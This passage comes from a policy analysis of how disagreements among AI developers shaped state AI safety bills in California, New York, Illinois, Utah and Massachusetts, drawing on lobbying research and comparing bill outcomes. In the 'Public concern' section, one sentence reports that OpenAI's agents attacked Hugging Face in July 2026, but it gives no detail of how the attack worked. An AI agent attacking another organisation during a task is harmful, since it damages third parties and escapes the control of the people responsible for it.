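Lastly, a split can leave trade associations without a common position. Hart (2003) observes in *Business Is Not an Interest Group* that large companies use their associations to block political strategies as well as to create them. Companies also lobby on their own, and in 1996 individual companies reported spending more on federal lobbying than all other types of organisation combined. A dissenting company can therefore try to keep its association quiet or contradict it. No AI developer has visibly silenced an association. The Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 53 and SB 315, although at least one large developer supported each. But legislators who hear from both sides have less reason to believe that an association speaks for the industry.

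### How a supportive company can weaken a bill

A company that gives technical advice will tend to recommend the tests it already runs and the documents it already writes. Fernandez called SB 315 a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". A baseline set at current practice stops companies from becoming less careful, but it requires little change from the company that helped set it. Legislators may also treat that company's approval as proof that a bill is reasonable, and hesitate to make it stricter.

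A company that offers conditional support has more bargaining power than a determined opponent. Legislators gain little by weakening a bill for a company that will oppose it anyway, but they may make large concessions to win the support of an undecided one. In 2024, Anthropic got about half of the changes it requested to SB 1047. OpenAI declared its opposition after the main amendments and requested no specific changes.

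A company's support for a bill may not last. Hart argues that companies change their positions more easily than advocacy groups do, because business conditions change faster than the commitments of a group's members and donors. A legislator who removes clauses from a bill to win a company's support could still lose that support later.

AI companies can also split over lenient bills. OpenAI, a leading developer, endorsed Illinois's SB 3444, which includes a liability shield. Anthropic's opposition then made it harder to present the shield as something the whole industry needed.

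### What studies of lobbying have found

*American Business and Political Power* (Smith, 2000), a study of American lawmaking since the Second World War, found that united business tended to lose unless the public was on its side. Many scholars have assumed nearly the opposite, that business is strongest when united. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media coverage, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. By this reasoning, united companies lose because their issues are publicized, not because they are united.

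In a review, Wilson (2001) admired Smith's book but thought it relied too heavily on some of its statistics. For example, Smith concluded that a weak economy does not make politicians defer to business, largely because he found no such relationship in his model. That result is risky evidence because public opinion and "pro-business" policy are both so hard to measure.

Smith was also writing about unity across the whole economy, not among five AI developers. *Capital United?* (Pagliari and Young, 2015) examines when companies in one sector help those in another, using 19,597 letters that organisations sent to regulators about 630 proposals in five sectors and five countries. Banks and energy companies received the most help from other businesses, while pharmaceutical companies mostly had to defend themselves. The study did not measure who won, but it suggests why SB 53 met less resistance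 than SB 1047. SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its heavier duties, which gave start-ups and their investors less reason to fight it. The exemption may have divided the opposition more than Anthropic's endorsement did.

#### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The most careful American evidence comes from Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*. They picked lobbyists at random from disclosure records and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, including many that newspapers ignored. They interviewed people on the different sides of each issue and followed it for four years to see who got what they wanted.

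When citizen groups or other interests opposed them, businesses had no advantage. They succeeded only about a quarter of the time over the shorter period studied, according to Penn State's *Businesses don't always get what they want*. By the end, they were doing about as well as citizen groups. In their summary for Good Authority, the researchers attribute the improvement partly to the election of George W. Bush, whose administration reversed several policies that business disliked.

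Business was unopposed on only nine of the 98 issues. It succeeded on eight of those nine (89 percent), while unopposed citizen groups succeeded 33 percent of the time.

*Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, estimated how likely different sides were to have at least partial success after four years. A side included everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. The table gives the predicted chances.

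| Organisations on the side | Defending current policy | Seeking change | Seeking change that the executive branch opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly business | 86% | 52% | 16% |
| Mainly citizen groups | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| A mix of business and citizen groups | 58% | 21% | 5% |

The bottom row probably doesn't apply to an alliance between Anthropic and safety groups, though it looks discouraging for one. The researchers classed a side as mainly citizen groups if those groups' share of its organisations exceeded that of every other type by at least 30 percentage points. A side with eight advocacy groups and one AI developer would easily qualify. The differences between mixed and single-interest sides were also only marginally significant. Hojnacki and colleagues suggest that mixed coalitions may form on issues that matter less to their members, but AI safety matters a great deal to groups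 that exist to promote it.

The other two comparisons in the table are more useful here. People who want a new law start at a disadvantage, and opposition from the executive branch makes it much worse. The paper provides little evidence about splits within business, because business opposed business in only eight of the 79 pairs of opposing sides.

#### European legislation

*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws proposed by the European Commission between 2008 and 2010. Citizen groups generally did better than business, and their advantage was larger on more controversial issues and on issues over which the European Parliament had more power.

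Dür and colleagues found that citizen groups still had an advantage after controlling for conflict among businesses. Such conflict therefore cannot explain the advantage, though it may still have an effect.

The European result may not carry over to American states. Most Commission proposals eventually become law, so European companies usually try to limit their losses. In Washington, or in a state with a sceptical governor, opponents can win by keeping any law from passing.

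#### What this suggests about AI bills

These studies suggest that businesses have the most influence over legislation when the public pays little attention. SB 1047 was widely publicized, and legislators passed it by large margins despite the industry's campaign, much as Smith would expect. The late amendments to SB 53, which removed the compliance audit, attracted far less attention. A split in the industry may matter most, if it matters at all, during such late amendments, when a developer can tell legislators that a clause is workable and few voters know the clause exists. Anthropic did not publicly defend the audit at the time, and it endorsed the bill after legislators had removed the audit.

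### Six AI bills compared

The decisive stage differed for each bill. For SB 1047 it was the governor's decision, for SB 53 it was the last amendments, and for the RAISE Act it was the talks with Governor Hochul. For the Illinois bills it was the legislature's spring session, and for Massachusetts it is the current negotiation between the two chambers.

| Bill | For | Against | Heaviest duty proposed | Heaviest duty that survived | Outcome |
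|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic leaned in favour | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | None, though the ban was still in the final text | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Anthropic | Trade associations, Andreessen Horowitz | Yearly compliance audit | Published safety framework and incident reports | Signed |
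| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had agreed to cuts | Trade associations and investors | Ban on releasing unsafe models | Detailed safety plan and 72-hour incident reports | Signed after cuts |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Published safety plan, in return for a liability shield | None | Not enacted |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Chamber of Progress; TechNet and a start-up coalition objected to the audits | Yearly compliance audit | The same, from 2028 | Signed |
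| Massachusetts Senate amendment (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | Independent risk evaluation every 120 days | Undecided | In negotiation |

A split in the industry does not guarantee a strict law, since developers disagreed over SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. The veto does not show that splits never help, because this one was lopsided. Three of the largest developers opposed the bill, and Anthropic's support was so guarded that Newsom could have read it as support or opposition.

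SB 315 shows that a new duty can pass even when the two developers that argue most are not split over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's yearly audits as a first for American AI legislation. Google's position is unclear, but it belongs to the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill.

No large developer publicly fought the final text of any of the three laws that governors signed. This could mean that avoiding a powerful opponent matters more than having a supporter. But the texts were also mild. Two bills that would have banned the release of dangerous models reached a governor. Newsom vetoed one, and Hochul insisted on rewriting the other. Both governors may have been reacting to the strictness of the bills, the anger of the companies, or both, and there are too few cases to tell which.

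The split over Massachusetts became public in August, too late to explain the Senate's vote in July. Anthropic's poll may have helped, and OpenAI may have objected earlier in private.

### Other explanations

#### Companies may choose bills that will pass anyway

Suppose legislators consider ten mild bills, each with an 80 percent chance of passing, and ten strict ones, each with a 20 percent chance. A company endorses only the mild ones, and its endorsement has no effect. Eight of the ten bills it endorsed should still pass, compared with only two of the others, so the company would look very influential.

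Developers endorsed SB 53 and the RAISE Act only after the main cuts to the bills, which fits this explanation well. Their support is more likely to have influenced SB 315, because OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it before either chamber had voted. However, SB 315 closely followed laws they already accepted.

Legislators may also weaken a bill in the hope that a company will endorse it. The company would then have influenced the text before taking a public position, but because its endorsement came after the changes, it would appear to have had no part in them.

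#### Public concern

A frightening incident can make legislators bolder and companies more cooperative at the same time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules and members of Congress wrote stricter bills. OpenAI's change of position may not have caused the stricter bills, since the attack could have prompted both.

But a split can also create some of the public attention that Smith considers important. A quarrel between two famous companies makes an easier story than a dispute about audit standards. Fortune (2026) introduced the rival Illinois bills as the latest round in the companies' "ongoing feud". Such coverage may have reached readers who would never have looked up a state bill on liability.

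#### Governors

Hojnacki and colleagues estimated that opposition from the executive branch lowered the predicted success of a business or citizen coalition seeking change by more than 30 percentage points. Governors have been at least as important to AI bills, as Newsom's veto in California and Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act in New York showed.

Governors also want credit for regulating AI. JB Pritzker said that Illinois was "leading the nation in holding Big Tech accountable", and Newsom published proposals in November to close what California called a federal oversight "gap", according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). But governors want AI companies to stay and invest, and a law that the leading developers accept lets a governor claim leadership with little risk of driving them away. Developers' support may therefore matter more to governors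 than to legislators, most of whom voted for SB 1047 without it.

Utah's HB 286 was about as mild as SB 53. It would have required large developers to provide a public safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it added child protection plans for popular chatbots. But it died after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed", as Broadband Breakfast reported. Its mildness did not save it from opposition by a president of the legislators' own party. Voters seem not to have punished its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

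#### Inaction in Congress

Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that he would not have taken it up if the federal government had acted. His statement is good evidence that states legislate because Congress has not. Federal inaction explains less about which bills succeed, because Congress had passed no AI safety law either when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when he signed SB 53.

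President Trump canceled a plan for federal vetting of frontier models a few days before SB 315's final passage, which may have made some Illinois legislators more determined to pass it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already testified for the bill.

### A better comparison

The six bills differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a split among developers. Comparing clauses within the same bill would be more informative, because the governor, the voters and Congress are the same for every clause and so can't easily explain why legislators keep one and drop another. Researchers would need to record each developer's position on each clause before legislators settled the text. They could then compare clauses that divided the developers with equally costly clauses that all of them opposed. If splits make stricter laws more likely, legislators should keep more of the clauses that divided the developers.

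SB 1047 provides a rough test of whether clauses are more likely to survive when the industry is divided over them. Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator all objected to the perjury clause, and legislators removed it. Meta objected to the duty of care for modified copies of a model, which was not among Anthropic's main complaints, and legislators kept it. One would expect this pattern if divisions protect clauses. But the perjury clause may have been easier to give up, and legislators kept the identity checks on computing customers even though Anthropic wanted them removed.

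The main obstacle to research is that companies make many of their requests in private. Massachusetts may become easier to study, because its voters chose in November to put the legislature and the governor's office under the state's public records law. According to NEPM, the Attorney General is still reviewing the measure, and the Senate's president says there are details to work out. Researchers would also need more states to compare. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If several of them take up nearly identical bills, as OpenAI has urged, researchers could see how the same clause fares under different governors.

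The Massachusetts negotiations are an early test. If the negotiators keep the 120-day evaluations and the governor signs them, it will be the first time a clause has survived the open opposition of two large developers, and Anthropic's support will look more valuable. If they keep only the audits, the result will be harder to interpret, since the evaluations are also more expensive than the audits. If the whole bill fails, the reason may have nothing to do with AI. The Senate's version also authorises $575.4 million of borrowing and makes a controversial change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).
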